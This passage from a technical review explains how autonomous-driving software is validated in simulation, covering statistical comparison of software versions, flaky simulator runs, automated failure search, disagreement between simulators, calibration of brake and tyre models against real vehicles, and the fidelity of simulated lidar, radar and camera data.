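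The update fixed 50 failures and introduced 40. The totals show only a net drop of 10 failures, which hides the 40 regressions. The overall pass rate in *ContinualDrive* similarly hid most of the new failures.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 90 scenarios in which the verdict changed. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The test compares the difference between fixes and new failures with the difference that chance would typically produce:

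z = (50 − 40) / √(50 + 40) ≈ 1.05

By the usual 95% standard, z would have to reach about 1.96, which with 90 changed verdicts requires at least 55 fixes against 35 new failures. Ninety coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 50 to 40 about a third of the time, so the result does not establish an improvement. A low z does not show that the versions are equally safe either, because a real difference may be too small to detect with this number of scenarios.

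The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the 40 new failures are all variants of one pedestrian crossing, a single fault may have caused them, and the data contain much less information than 90 independent changes would. The calculation gives every scenario equal weight, so preventing 50 scraped kerbs would outweigh injuring 40 cyclists. Engineers therefore have to examine the new failures individually, whatever the value of z.

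This affects how a developer sets its pass criterion. The Modena rule, under which a single failure blocks a change, suits a few scenarios that the car normally passes. It would block every release if applied to a suite of 10,000 difficult scenarios. A developer with such a suite has to decide in advance which new failures will block a release, which ones a reviewer may accept, and how much worse the car may perform on any group of scenarios.

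### When identical runs give different verdicts

A comparison of software versions is easiest to interpret if each version always passes or always fails a given scenario. In many simulators, the same version can pass a test on one run and fail it on another with nothing changed, and engineers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are in five combinations of driving software, simulator and type of test. They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination, or 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times.

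They judged the runs by up to four requirements: staying in the lane, keeping clear of other vehicles, keeping clear of fixed objects and reaching the destination. Coming within half a metre of another vehicle, for example, counted as a collision. Where the simulator allowed it, they fixed the random seeds, and they made both simulators advance in step with the driving software. Many verdicts still changed:

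| Driving software and test | Simulator | Tests with changing verdicts, by requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in autopilot, in traffic | CARLA | 4–16% |
| Pylot, built from separate modules, in traffic | CARLA | 0–6% |
| Transfuser, an end-to-end network, in traffic | CARLA | 0–40% |
| Built-in autopilot, in traffic | BeamNG | 22–74% |
| Built-in autopilot, alone on a single-lane road | BeamNG | 1% |

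The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and autopilot, so flakiness depends heavily on what the test contains. Transfuser was flakier than Pylot on lane-keeping, perhaps because its single network reacts to tiny differences between images that Pylot's separate controller smooths out. That comparison involves only one system of each kind.

Amini and colleagues found that the neural networks in Pylot and Transfuser always gave the same output for the same input. They suspect that repeated tests give different results because of the timing of messages between simulator and software, random noise that the simulators add to images, and the surrounding traffic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing as other possible causes.

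The researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests. In 28 of them, the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as hitting another car in some runs and missing it in others. In 11, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning round. Only one test showed something impossible, when the streets disappeared. Deleting flaky tests would therefore remove many of the borderline cases that engineers most need to examine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) nevertheless reports discarding the 1 to 5% of tests that proved flaky.

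Even if only 1% of scenarios are flaky, they can distort a comparison between versions. If 100 of the 10,000 scenarios are flaky and each fails half the time, two runs of unchanged software will differ in about 50 verdicts, with roughly 25 apparent fixes and 25 apparent regressions. More than half of the 90 changes in the example could then be noise. Engineers can measure this noise by running the old version against itself, much as Waymo did when it repeated its evaluation about ten times. Flaky tests also waste time in automated checks. Under the Modena rule, a test that fails at random in one run out of ten would block a tenth of all harmless changes.

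Repeating each test gives a better estimate of how often it fails. When Amini and colleagues checked whether Pylot kept clear of other vehicles, they found 19 failing tests by running each test once and 66 by running each ten times. A scenario that fails 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of passing all ten runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

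To run fewer simulations, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which tests were worth repeating. For Pylot, this cut the number of simulations from 10,000 to 3,631. The worst outcomes found this way were worse than those from running each test once, but not as bad as those from running every test ten times. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each pairing of simulator and driving software because they doubted that a classifier trained on one pairing would work for another. An update to the driving software might therefore make a classifier unreliable.

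Engineers also have to decide how to combine the results of repeated runs. If a single bad run fails the test, a version that gets more runs tends to fail more tests. If the result depends on the majority of runs, a car can pass despite hitting a cyclist in three runs out of ten. Engineers can avoid both problems by giving both versions the same number of runs and comparing how often each one fails.

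Repeating a test does not correct an error that occurs in every run, such as simulated brakes that are always too strong. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore treat flakiness as separate from the reality gap. A car that crashes in 30% of simulated runs does not necessarily have a 30% chance of crashing on the road, because the random variation in the simulator may differ greatly from that in real sensors, tyres and traffic.

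### Searching for new failures

Researchers have also developed programs that look for failures outside a fixed set of test scenarios. Such a program might vary a pedestrian's speed and how far the car is from the pedestrian when they step out. It scores each run by how close the car came to failing, then uses the scores to choose the next scenarios.

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) fit a statistical model to the runs completed so far. For every untried combination of settings, the model estimates how dangerous the scenario will be and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then favours scenarios that are predicted to be dangerous or whose estimates are very uncertain. In tests of a motion planner, it found groups of failures with ten to a hundred times fewer simulations than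 trying every combination on a grid. The planner drove only on a straight, two-lane highway, which the researchers call oversimplified. They also warn against the alternative of training simulated road users to provoke failures, because the training has to start again whenever the driving software changes.

The number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of whether an update is better. The search adapts to the software under test, so two versions face different scenarios. It also looks for failures, so the share of scenarios that fail does not show how often failures would occur on the road. Engineers can run both versions on every scenario found, but the way they chose the scenarios can still bias the result. Suppose a suite consists of 100 scenarios that the old version failed once, and that it has a 50% chance of failing each one on any run. An identical new version would pass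 about 50 of them and appear to have fixed those failures. Running the old version again would reveal the mistake, because it would also pass about 50.

### When simulators disagree

Searches need many runs, which makes fast, simple simulators attractive. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested how far such simulators can replace detailed ones by running 592 scenarios in both kinds. For the driving software Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the exact positions of obstacles and used a basic model of the car's motion, while the detailed one simulated lidar and more of the physics. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

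These figures overstate how good the simple simulators are, because two simulators would agree perfectly if every scenario passed in both, even though they found no failures. Nearly all the agreement here was on passes, since only 1.7% of all the scenarios failed in both kinds of simulator.

The SimFusion program learns where the two kinds of simulator tend to agree and uses the simple one only there. In three-hour searches for emergency-braking failures, it found an average of 247, compared with 76 when the researchers used only the detailed simulator. They confirmed all of these failures in the detailed simulator. They also reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator. In the detailed one, 20% of the emergency-braking sample and 16% of the FrenetiX sample failed. SimFusion could therefore help engineers find faults quickly, but they might miss serious ones if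 they used it to approve a release.

Simulators of similar complexity also give different results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three lane-keeping networks in the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

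When the researchers searched for failures in one of three simulators, an average of only 47% recurred in both of the others. Their method, MultiSim, runs each scenario in two simulators during the search and favours scenarios in which the car comes close to failing in both. Of the failures it found, 70% recurred in the third simulator. A failure counted as recurring only if it appeared in all five reruns. The best pair of simulators depended on the software. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures recurred for one network but only 25% for another, so a pair that works well for the current version may not work well for its replacement.

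Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) also used two simulators in *Two is Better Than One*, which introduced the digital-siblings method. They generated tests in each simulator, ran them in the other, and reported a failure only where the two agreed. They compared the results with those of a digital twin, a simulator built to reproduce one particular vehicle, in this case a 1:16-scale electric model car. The two simulators together predicted failures in the twin better than either did alone, which suggests that combining simulators can cancel some of their individual quirks. But the twin is also a simulator, so the comparison does not show how well the method would predict failures of the physical car.

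Simulators can agree because they share an error. In the MultiSim experiments, the researchers gave all three simulators the same sunny weather and asphalt road across green grass. Two of the simulators, Udacity and Donkey, also use the same game engine and type of physics. If every simulator leaves out wet leaves or a delay in the brakes, a car can pass its tests in all of them and still crash on a real road.

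Requiring agreement can also hide a real fault. If only one of three simulators models the brake delay, it may be the only one in which the car hits the pedestrian, and MultiSim would treat the collision as a quirk of that simulator. Scenarios on which the simulators disagree are still good candidates for a physical test, because their results depend on modeling choices. Engineers have to measure how the real car stops to find out which simulator models the brakes correctly.

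## Matching simulated braking to the real vehicle

A simulated car stops only as realistically as its brake and tyre models allow. But the studies of the reality gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed dealt mainly with perception and with the realism of scenarios and road users.

### From the brake command to the road

The driving software decides how hard the car should slow down, and a controller converts that decision into a command for the brakes. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a race car whose software requests an acceleration, while the car accepts only throttle, gear and brake-pressure commands, so a second controller works out what pressure to apply. The command then crosses the car's internal network, a pump or motor starts to move, and pressure builds in the brakes.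 For the first few tenths of a second after the command, the car is still travelling at almost its original speed.

The brakes slow the wheels, but the force that slows the car comes from the tyres. That force cannot exceed the friction coefficient μ times the load on the tyre, and braking and steering share the limit:

√(Fx² + Fy²) ≤ μFz

Here Fx is the braking force, Fy the sideways force and Fz the load. If μ is 0.9, a typical value for dry asphalt, the car can brake at no more than 0.9 × 9.81 ≈ 8.8 m/s². If it is swerving with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², only about 7.3 m/s² is left for braking.

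When the braking force exceeds the tyres' grip, the wheels begin to lock, and the anti-lock controller releases and reapplies the brake pressure many times a second. The average braking force then depends on how well the controller works on that surface, so a simulator that assumes perfect grip throughout will stop the car too soon.

Load and slope also affect deceleration. In a gentle stop, the same brake force slows a full car less than an empty one. In a very hard stop the difference is smaller, because the extra weight also presses the tyres harder against the road. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², however hard the car brakes.

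### How small errors change the verdict

The simplest estimate of stopping distance combines all of this into two numbers, a delay *t* and a constant deceleration *a*. For a car travelling at speed *v*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead and the software immediately commands full braking. The simulator uses a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the real car has a delay of 0.3 seconds and decelerates at 7 m/s².

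| Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Result at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (simulated) | 8 m/s² (simulated) | 29.0 m | Stops with 1 m to spare |
| 0.3 s (real) | 8 m/s² (simulated) | 31.0 m | Hits at 4 m/s |
| 0.2 s (simulated) | 7 m/s² (real) | 32.6 m | Hits at 6 m/s |
| 0.3 s (real) | 7 m/s² (real) | 34.6 m | Hits at 8 m/s |

The simulator gives false confidence here, and either error alone would have been enough to cause it. The real car covers 6 of the 30 metres during the delay before its brakes start to work. Over the remaining 24 metres, it slows to an impact speed of √(20² − 2 × 7 × 24) = 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

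The gap between simulated and real stopping distances grows quickly with speed, from 1.9 metres at 10 m/s to 5.6 metres at 20 m/s and 11 metres at 30 m/s. A brake model that looks accurate at car-park speeds can therefore be badly wrong on a fast road.

Engineers can also work backwards from the stopping distance to the braking required. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the real car would have to slow down by at least 8.3 m/s² to stop in time, which requires a friction coefficient of about 0.85. A scenario that the car passes only with that much grip is a poor basis for approving a release, since damp roads and worn tyres can easily provide less.

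The formula leaves out the gradual rise in brake force. If the deceleration climbs steadily from zero to its full value over 0.2 seconds, the effect is nearly the same as an extra 0.1 seconds of delay, which adds about 2 metres at 20 m/s. The formula also leaves out changes in grip during the stop and the cycling of the anti-lock system, unless the engineers choose an average deceleration that includes them.

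Self-driving software can hesitate, brake gently at first or ease off too early, and such behaviour may be common. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that most of eight openly available autopilots lacked rationality and determinacy, which it treats as important for valid testing. If engineers calibrated a brake model using stops ordered by an erratic autopilot, they could easily mistake the software's behaviour for that of the brakes. They therefore begin by sending the brakes fixed commands.

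### Calibration, step by step

In *A Vehicle Simulation Model and Automated Driving Features Validation*, Matute-Peaspan, Zubizarreta-Pico and Diaz-Briceno (2020) explain how they matched simulated braking to that of a Renault Twizy, a small electric car to which they had added motors that work the brake pedal and steering wheel. They first tested the motors alone, sending sudden commands of different sizes to measure how far and how fast each motor could move. The manufacturer supplied the basic motor data. The researchers then used the test results to adjust the simulated communication delay, the motor's speed limit and its controller settings by hand.

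Next, the researchers drove the car in a straight line with a series of acceleration and braking commands, separated by periods with no command. These periods are useful because air drag and rolling resistance slow the car even when the brakes are off, and a model that ignored these forces would overestimate the brakes' power. The researchers compared the measured speed and acceleration with the simulated values and repeated the tuning until the model fitted.

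They let driving software, a traffic-jam assistant that followed a simulated vehicle ahead, control the car only after these open-loop tests. This order makes faults easier to trace because a controller that constantly corrects the car's speed can hide a weak brake model by pressing the pedal a little harder. The error may then show up only in an emergency, when the pedal is already fully down.

A robotaxi that drives at city speeds needs a wider range of brake runs. On a closed course, a crew can fit the car with accurate positioning, acceleration and brake-pressure sensors, then brake from several speeds, with the car empty and full, on dry and wet surfaces. The crew needs several speeds because errors in the model's delay and deceleration can cancel out at one speed. A model with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8.14 m/s² would match the stopping distance of the real car in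 the example at 20 m/s, but would stop 3 metres too early at 30 m/s.

Using several speeds separates the two numbers. Dividing the formula by *v* gives a straight line:

stopping distance / *v* = *t* + *v* / (2*a*)

Engineers can plot the left-hand side against speed. The point where the line meets the vertical axis gives the delay, and the slope gives the deceleration. In the example, the real car's stops from 10 and 20 m/s give 1.014 and 1.729 seconds, and the line through them gives a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s². Real measurements scatter around the line, so crews repeat each run. They can also estimate the delay from the recorded brake pressure and acceleration.

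Some of the test runs have to include braking hard enough to reach the limit of the tyres' grip. A gentle stop uses only part of the available grip, so a simulation with far too much friction can still reproduce it exactly.

The engineers then compare the fitted model with runs that they held back. If they calibrated it on stops from 10 and 20 m/s, they might check it on stops from 15 m/s and from 25 m/s, where it has to extrapolate. If the model fails, they can improve the model or the measurements. Once they have used a held-back run to correct the model, that run is no longer an independent check, and they need a new one.

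### Putting the real brakes in the loop

Brakes can be harder to model than the rest of the vehicle, especially the compressed-air brakes of a lorry. Salaani, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *An Applied Review of Simulation Validation Approaches on a Vehicle Dynamics Model*, avoided part of this problem by connecting a simulated lorry to a test bench with real air-brake hardware. In this kind of set-up, the air pressure comes from physical valves and pipes, and the computer calculates the lorry's response. The tyres and road are still simulated, so the grip can be wrong even when the brake delay is accurate.

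The work, published by NHTSA, simulated braking in a medium-duty International 4300 truck. The engineers started with a general-purpose truck model, entered the measured mass and centre of gravity, and adjusted other parameters using track data. They then compared simulated and real stops from 96.6 and 48.3 km/h (60 and 30 mph). They used the laws of motion to check the braking distances, inspected graphs by eye and applied statistical tests.

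The mixture of methods reflects a gap in the standards. ISO 19364, a 2016 international standard for checking vehicle simulations, did not help with the braking tests because it covers only sideways motion, such as the response to a slowly turning steering wheel. Earlier official use of simulation also concentrated on steering. For example, UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers car brakes, allowed a manufacturer to test electronic stability control on one version of a car and use simulation to show that other versions complied. Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, but the simulation was used to check whether the car would keep to its course.

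### Choosing a tolerance

Salaani and colleagues favoured judging a model by the distribution of its errors. Engineers subtract the measured value from the simulated one, sort the differences by size, and find the share within a chosen limit. A rule might require, for instance, that 90% of the deceleration errors be smaller than 0.5 m/s². This is more informative than having someone look at a graph and rate the match "good" or "excellent", and it gives different teams a common way to state how accurate a model is.

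However, the 90% rule can miss the error that matters most in an emergency stop. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that its brake delay is 0.1 seconds too short. The simulated deceleration is wrong for 0.1 seconds at the start of the stop and for another 0.1 seconds at the end, when the simulated car has halted and the real one has not. Together these make up about 6% of a stop from 20 m/s, so the model would satisfy the rule even though the real car would travel 2 metres further than the simulated one. A tolerance for collision tests should therefore include stopping distance.

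The same percentage error in deceleration causes a larger error in braking distance at higher speeds. Matute-Peaspan and colleagues accepted relative errors below 10% on a test route with a speed limit of 5 m/s. At that speed, overstating a deceleration of 7 m/s² by 10% shortens the simulated braking distance by 16 centimetres, compared with 2.6 metres at 20 m/s. Their tolerance was reasonable for a traffic-jam assistant, but it would be far too loose for a car that has to stop for pedestrians on a 70 km/h road.

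The direction of the error also matters. If the simulated car stops a metre short of where the real one would, the simulation may miss a collision. In the track comparisons that Kusano and colleagues describe, the simulated car usually had to be level with or ahead of the real one. This makes missed collisions less likely but produces more false alarms, because a simulated car that stops too late will sometimes hit something the real car would have avoided.

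### Waymo's hard-braking check

Waymo said in 2020 that it checks simulated braking on a closed course because, for a scenario that requires hard braking, it needs to know that the simulation reproduces what the real car does "using the same braking profile". When the simulated and real cars follow the same braking profile, the driving software's decisions don't affect the comparison. If the two cars stop in different places, the cause is an error in the model of the car or the road, or in the measurements.

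In that account, Waymo did not state a tolerance or the speeds, loads and surfaces it tested. It said that its cars have a second set of brake actuators in case the first fails, and that its requirements cover performance with and without a fault. A simulator used to test such failures needs separate measurements of the car stopping on its backup brakes, which may respond more slowly.

A developer has to repeat the calibration when it changes the brakes, tyres or vehicle. When Waymo described its check, it was adding the electric Jaguar I-PACE to a fleet made up almost entirely of Chrysler Pacifica minivans. A brake model fitted to the minivan would have been weak evidence of how the Jaguar brakes. Tyres also wear and brake pads heat up, so even an accurate model of one well-maintained test car may not represent the whole fleet. Engineers can allow for this by running important scenarios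 with a range of delays and friction values, including the worst they expect on the road.

Most software updates don't change the brakes, but the old calibration may still be unsuitable if the new version drives differently. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) defines a model's validity domain as the set of operating conditions in which the model is sufficiently valid. If the previous version rarely braked harder than 4 m/s² and the new one brakes later, at 8 m/s², the car may now be operating outside the domain that engineers checked. Interactions between models can also make a combined simulation inaccurate, even when each model has passed its own tests.

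### Which parts of the model matter most

Sagmeister and colleagues tested how much detail a vehicle model needs, using a recording of the Technical University of Munich's driverless race car at Monza in June 2023. The car reached 267 km/h on the recorded lap. Their most detailed model treats the car as a body on four separately sprung wheels and tracks 35 quantities. They simplified this model in several ways and ran each version 30 times, with the same steering and speed controller following the path planned on the recorded lap. Their main measure was the furthest the car strayed sideways from that path.

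The detailed model came within about 0.1 metres of the real value on average. Leaving out how weight shifts between the tyres during hard driving doubled the error to about 0.2 metres. Models with simplified tyres and a "single-track" model, which merges the left and right wheels, were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, or more than 40%. Many researchers use single-track models to test controllers, but Sagmeister and colleagues advise against it.

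All but one of the models predicted that the car would stay closer to its path than it did. The exception was a version in which the researchers had reduced the tyres' grip by 10%. Wind or dirt on the track may explain some of the difference, but underestimating how far the car strays gives testers false confidence.

Removing the actuator delay from the steering and engine barely changed the largest deviation, but it made the simulation less accurate over the whole lap. In slower simulated laps, most simplifications mattered less, but the effect of ignoring the delay did not shrink. A delay is therefore worth including even for ordinary driving, particularly since a very simple model of it already helps.

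Reducing tyre grip by 10% barely changed how the car drove at low acceleration. Close to the tyres' limit, the same reduction had more than 18 times the effect of any of the simplifications. A developer with limited track time would probably gain more from measuring tyre grip on several surfaces than from modelling the suspension in fine detail.

These comparisons at other speeds used the detailed model as the reference because no real laps existed for them. The researchers compared the simulation with only one real lap. They also lacked data for the tyres and suspension, so they tuned those parameters to make the simulated car follow its path as the real one had. They do not describe keeping a separate lap for validation, so the detailed model's close match mostly shows that the calibration worked. The study examined path-following rather than stopping distance, and it used a stiff race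 car with a controller designed to tolerate disturbances. The researchers expect similar trends in other vehicles, and a less robust controller could make the differences larger.

### The right turn with the wrong forces

A model can also reproduce the outcome of a manoeuvre while getting the forces badly wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a learned controller that performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller had succeeded in about 90% of attempts under the conditions used to develop it. The researchers then ran it 1,152 times in CARLA, varying the weather, the starting state and the timing of the controller's switches between phases. In 195 runs (16.9%), the car met the researchers' criteria for completing the turn and being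 stable at the end.

Some of these failures may be due more to the simulator than to the controller. Every run that began half a second after the program placed the car on the road failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Of the runs that started at least two seconds later, 17 to 27% succeeded. A simulated brake test could have the same problem if it places a car on the road already moving at 20 m/s and introduces a pedestrian immediately.

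The researchers then performed two J-turns in a car park, using a Mini Cooper fitted with robotic controls. They chose a low reversing speed at which the simulator predicted the car could complete the turn safely.

| Measure | First real turn | Second real turn | Average of successful simulated turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rate of turning | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
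| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak body roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The car turned round as the simulation predicted, and the angle at which it slid also agreed closely. But the simulated sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value and physically implausible. The highest friction coefficient in the simulated trials was 0.9, which allows about 8.8 m/s², around half the average peak that CARLA produced.

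The real car reached only 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in the simulated runs made under the controller's development conditions. Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute most of the difference in turning rate to this difference in speed. Speed cannot explain the difference in roll, because a car that accelerates harder sideways should lean more, and the simulated car leaned only about a tenth as much as the real one. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

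Two real turns, both in conditions the simulator had marked as safe, are too few to show how often its predictions are right. The crew did not try any of the manoeuvres that failed in simulation, so the study cannot show how many of those failures were false alarms. The study does show why engineers should compare several quantities. Anyone who had checked only the change in heading would have concluded that the simulator was accurate, and might then have trusted it to predict a skid or a rollover.

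For an emergency stop, the quantities to compare include the stopping distance, the stopping time and how far the car's nose dips. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for learned driving simulators, measures all three, along with the speed of the dip. A simulated car with overly stiff suspension might stop in the right place while staying almost level. The real car's cameras and lidar would tilt towards the road as it braked, giving the software a different view of a pedestrian than it had in simulation.

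## Matching simulated cameras, lidar and radar to real sensors

An accurate brake model does not help if the simulated car detects a pedestrian sooner than the real one would. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s. In simulation, its lidar detects a pedestrian 80 metres ahead, but the real lidar detects the same person only at 60 metres, one second later. In both cases, the software takes half a second to confirm the detection, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. The car then slows at 7 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one.

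| Pedestrian detected at | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m (simulated) | Stops 35 m short | Stops 14 m short |
| 60 m (real) | Stops 15 m short | Hits at 7 m/s |

On the dry road the lost second makes no difference to the verdict. On the wet road the simulator gives false confidence.

### Ideal sensors, fitted errors and raw data

Engineers use the term "sensor model" for very different things. In *Towards a Generally Accepted Validation Methodology for Sensor Models* (2019), Rosenberger, Wendler and colleagues sort these models by how they produce their data.

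An ideal sensor takes the true positions of other road users from the simulator and gives them to the planner as a list of objects. Engineers can limit the list to objects within a range matched to the real sensor's, as Volvo did. Even then, the list may include a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Ideal sensors are fast and useful for testing a new planner, but they bypass the perception software, so tests that use them cannot show whether an update has made that software worse.

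A more realistic model adds errors fitted to real measurements, such as missed pedestrians, false objects and wrong positions. Its overall error rates can be right even if the errors occur in an unrealistic pattern. Suppose the model misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, at random. At ten frames a second, the chance that it misses the person for a whole second is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A real detector that has trouble detecting people in dark coats might miss the same person for that whole second every time. If engineers fitted the errors to one detector's output, they have to fit them again after retraining that detector.

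To run a new detector in simulation, engineers need raw camera images, lidar points or radar signals. Physical models calculate how light or radio waves travel through the scene, reflect off surfaces and reach the sensor. These models need detailed information about shapes and materials, and far more computing power than simulating an ideal sensor. Some newer simulators instead use neural networks to rebuild scenes from recordings.

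### Why raw data is hard to simulate

A lidar sends out a pulse of infrared light and times the echo. Half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. The lidar records a point only if the echo stands out from sunlight and other noise. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, give an equation for the strength of the echo, which in simplified form is:

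received power ∝ σ × η / R⁴

Here R is the distance and η is the share of the light that survives losses in the air and the sensor. The target's effective size, σ, depends on its area, its material and its angle to the beam. For a surface that fills the beam, σ grows with R², so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a quarter. For an object much smaller than the beam, the same doubling cuts the echo to a sixteenth.

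Many simulators leave all this out. They send out infinitely thin rays and record a point wherever each one first hits something, even on black paint or at a glancing angle, where a real lidar might receive nothing. These missing returns could explain the 20-metre difference in the pedestrian example. The number of beams that hit a person falls with the square of the distance, so only 56% as many hit a person at 80 metres as at 60. If a dark coat absorbs so much light that 44% of the real echoes don't register, the real lidar records only as many points at 60 metres as the simulated one does at 80. A detector that needs that many points will then detect the pedestrian at 80 metres in simulation but only at 60 metres in reality.

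Real lidars also record points that a simple simulator leaves out. A pulse can pass partly through glass or leaves and return two echoes, or bounce off a shiny lorry and produce a point floating behind it. Exhaust, fog and spray reflect light too. Movement also distorts the scan, because a spinning lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings. A car at 30 m/s moves 3 metres in that time, so its outline is stretched or squashed.

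Radar is even harder to simulate. Radio waves bounce off the road, crash barriers and other cars, so an echo can reach the sensor indirectly and make a vehicle appear where there is none. Holder, Rosenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Measurements revealing Challenges in Radar Sensor Modeling for Virtual Validation*, measured this multipath effect and two other difficulties: radar cannot always separate objects that are close together, and the strength of an object's echo depends heavily on the viewing angle. Drain covers and barriers also add unwanted echoes, known as clutter. The radar discards signals below a threshold to suppress noise and clutter, so a simulator with a slightly wrong threshold can create false objects or miss a pedestrian.

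Cameras are hard to simulate partly because the lens, sensor and image processing all change the picture. NVIDIA divides its camera model into these three parts and the light in the scene. A lens bends straight lines and produces flare. The sensor adds noise, and a long exposure blurs movement. When a car leaves a tunnel, the automatic exposure may need several frames to adjust, and a pedestrian could disappear into the glare during those frames. The camera also reduces noise, sharpens edges and corrects colours before the driving software receives the image. A simulated picture can look realistic to a person but lack the noise and sharpening found in the real pictures used to train a neural network.

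### Three levels of comparison

Engineers can compare a simulated sensor with the real one at three levels, each with its own measures:

- **The raw signal.** Rosenberger and colleagues divide the space around the car into small cells. Their occupied cells ratio is the share of the cells containing real lidar points that the simulated lidar also fills. A perfect match scores 1.
- **What the perception software detects.** Manivasagam and colleagues run the same detector on real and simulated data. They treat its detections in the real data as correct and score how closely the simulated detections match them. This detection agreement is also 1 for a perfect match.
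- **What the car then does.** Manivasagam and colleagues measure how far apart the car's planned positions are, five seconds ahead, when the software receives real and simulated data. In a closed-loop test, engineers can compare stopping distances and verdicts.

Simulated sensor data can closely match the real signal and still produce different detections, because perception software is barely affected by some errors and magnifies others. According to Rosenberger and colleagues, noise in lidar points has little effect on tracking, but the length and width of a vehicle's L-shaped outline matter a great deal. A simulator could therefore fill nearly all the right cells and still cause tracking errors by losing the few points that mark the corner of a car.

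Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021), in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, found a mismatch in the other direction. They recorded radar data on a proving ground while precise satellite and motion sensors logged the vehicles' movements, then rebuilt the drives in simulation with three radar models. The ideal model placed points around the outline of each vehicle, the data-driven model generated points from patterns learned from real measurements, and the ray-traced model calculated reflections.

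In one test, a car drove a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar. The ideal model's points were the least realistic, with a distance score of 0.38 (0 is perfect), against 0.15 for the ray-traced model and 0.05 for the data-driven one. Yet when the tracking software used the ideal model's points, the box it drew around the car overlapped best with the box it drew from real data, scoring 0.55 (1 is perfect) against 0.35 for each of the other models. The ray-traced model gave the most accurate position for the car, so the best model differed even between two measures of the same tracker's output.

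Ngo and colleagues averaged the measures into one score, weighting each level of evaluation equally. The ray-traced model scored best in almost every scenario, but the data-driven model came closest to reality when several vehicles crossed in front of the radar. The models were generally less accurate with several vehicles than with one, probably because they left out multipath reflections. The average is convenient for choosing a model, but the errors in position and in the number of vehicles detected are more useful to an engineer testing emergency braking.

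### Which lidar errors change the car's plan

Manivasagam and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company Waabi, followed lidar errors through to the car's plan. They recorded twenty 20-second clips on the US-101 motorway in California with three lidars. They rebuilt each scene in simulation, with every vehicle in its recorded place, and ran the same driving software on the real and simulated lidar data. Then they changed one feature of the simulation at a time, or two together:

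| Simulated lidar | Detection agreement | Distance between plans after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Basic simulator | 0.77 | 3.2 m |
| Other vehicles frozen during each scan | 0.49 | 4.6 m |
| Returns that the real lidar lost removed | 0.75 | 3.3 m |
| Extra echoes added | 0.79 | 2.7 m |
| Stray points added | 0.81 | 3.2 m |
| Distances corrected | 0.88 | 1.8 m |
| Distances corrected and lost returns removed | 0.93 | 0.9 m |
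| Vehicles taken from computer models and cleaned-up scans | 0.72 | 3.1 m |

Freezing the other vehicles during each scan, as many research simulators do, hurt the match between simulation and reality the most. Adding extra echoes, which accounted for only about 5% of the points, brought the plans made from simulated and real data half a metre closer together. Adding stray points improved detection agreement but didn't change the plans. Changing the vehicle models lowered detection agreement but brought the plans slightly closer. The researchers suggest that the new models may have been better for the vehicles that mattered most to the planner, such as those directly ahead and behind.

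Removing lost returns made the simulation slightly worse on its own, but much better when combined with corrected distances. Engineers who add one realistic effect at a time could therefore reject a change that would help once they had fixed something else.

Like an overall pass rate, a detector's average accuracy can hide differences in individual results. When the researchers added extra echoes and stray points, detection agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.83. But a common measure of realism, the gap between the detector's average precision on real and simulated data, widened from 0.047 to 0.056.

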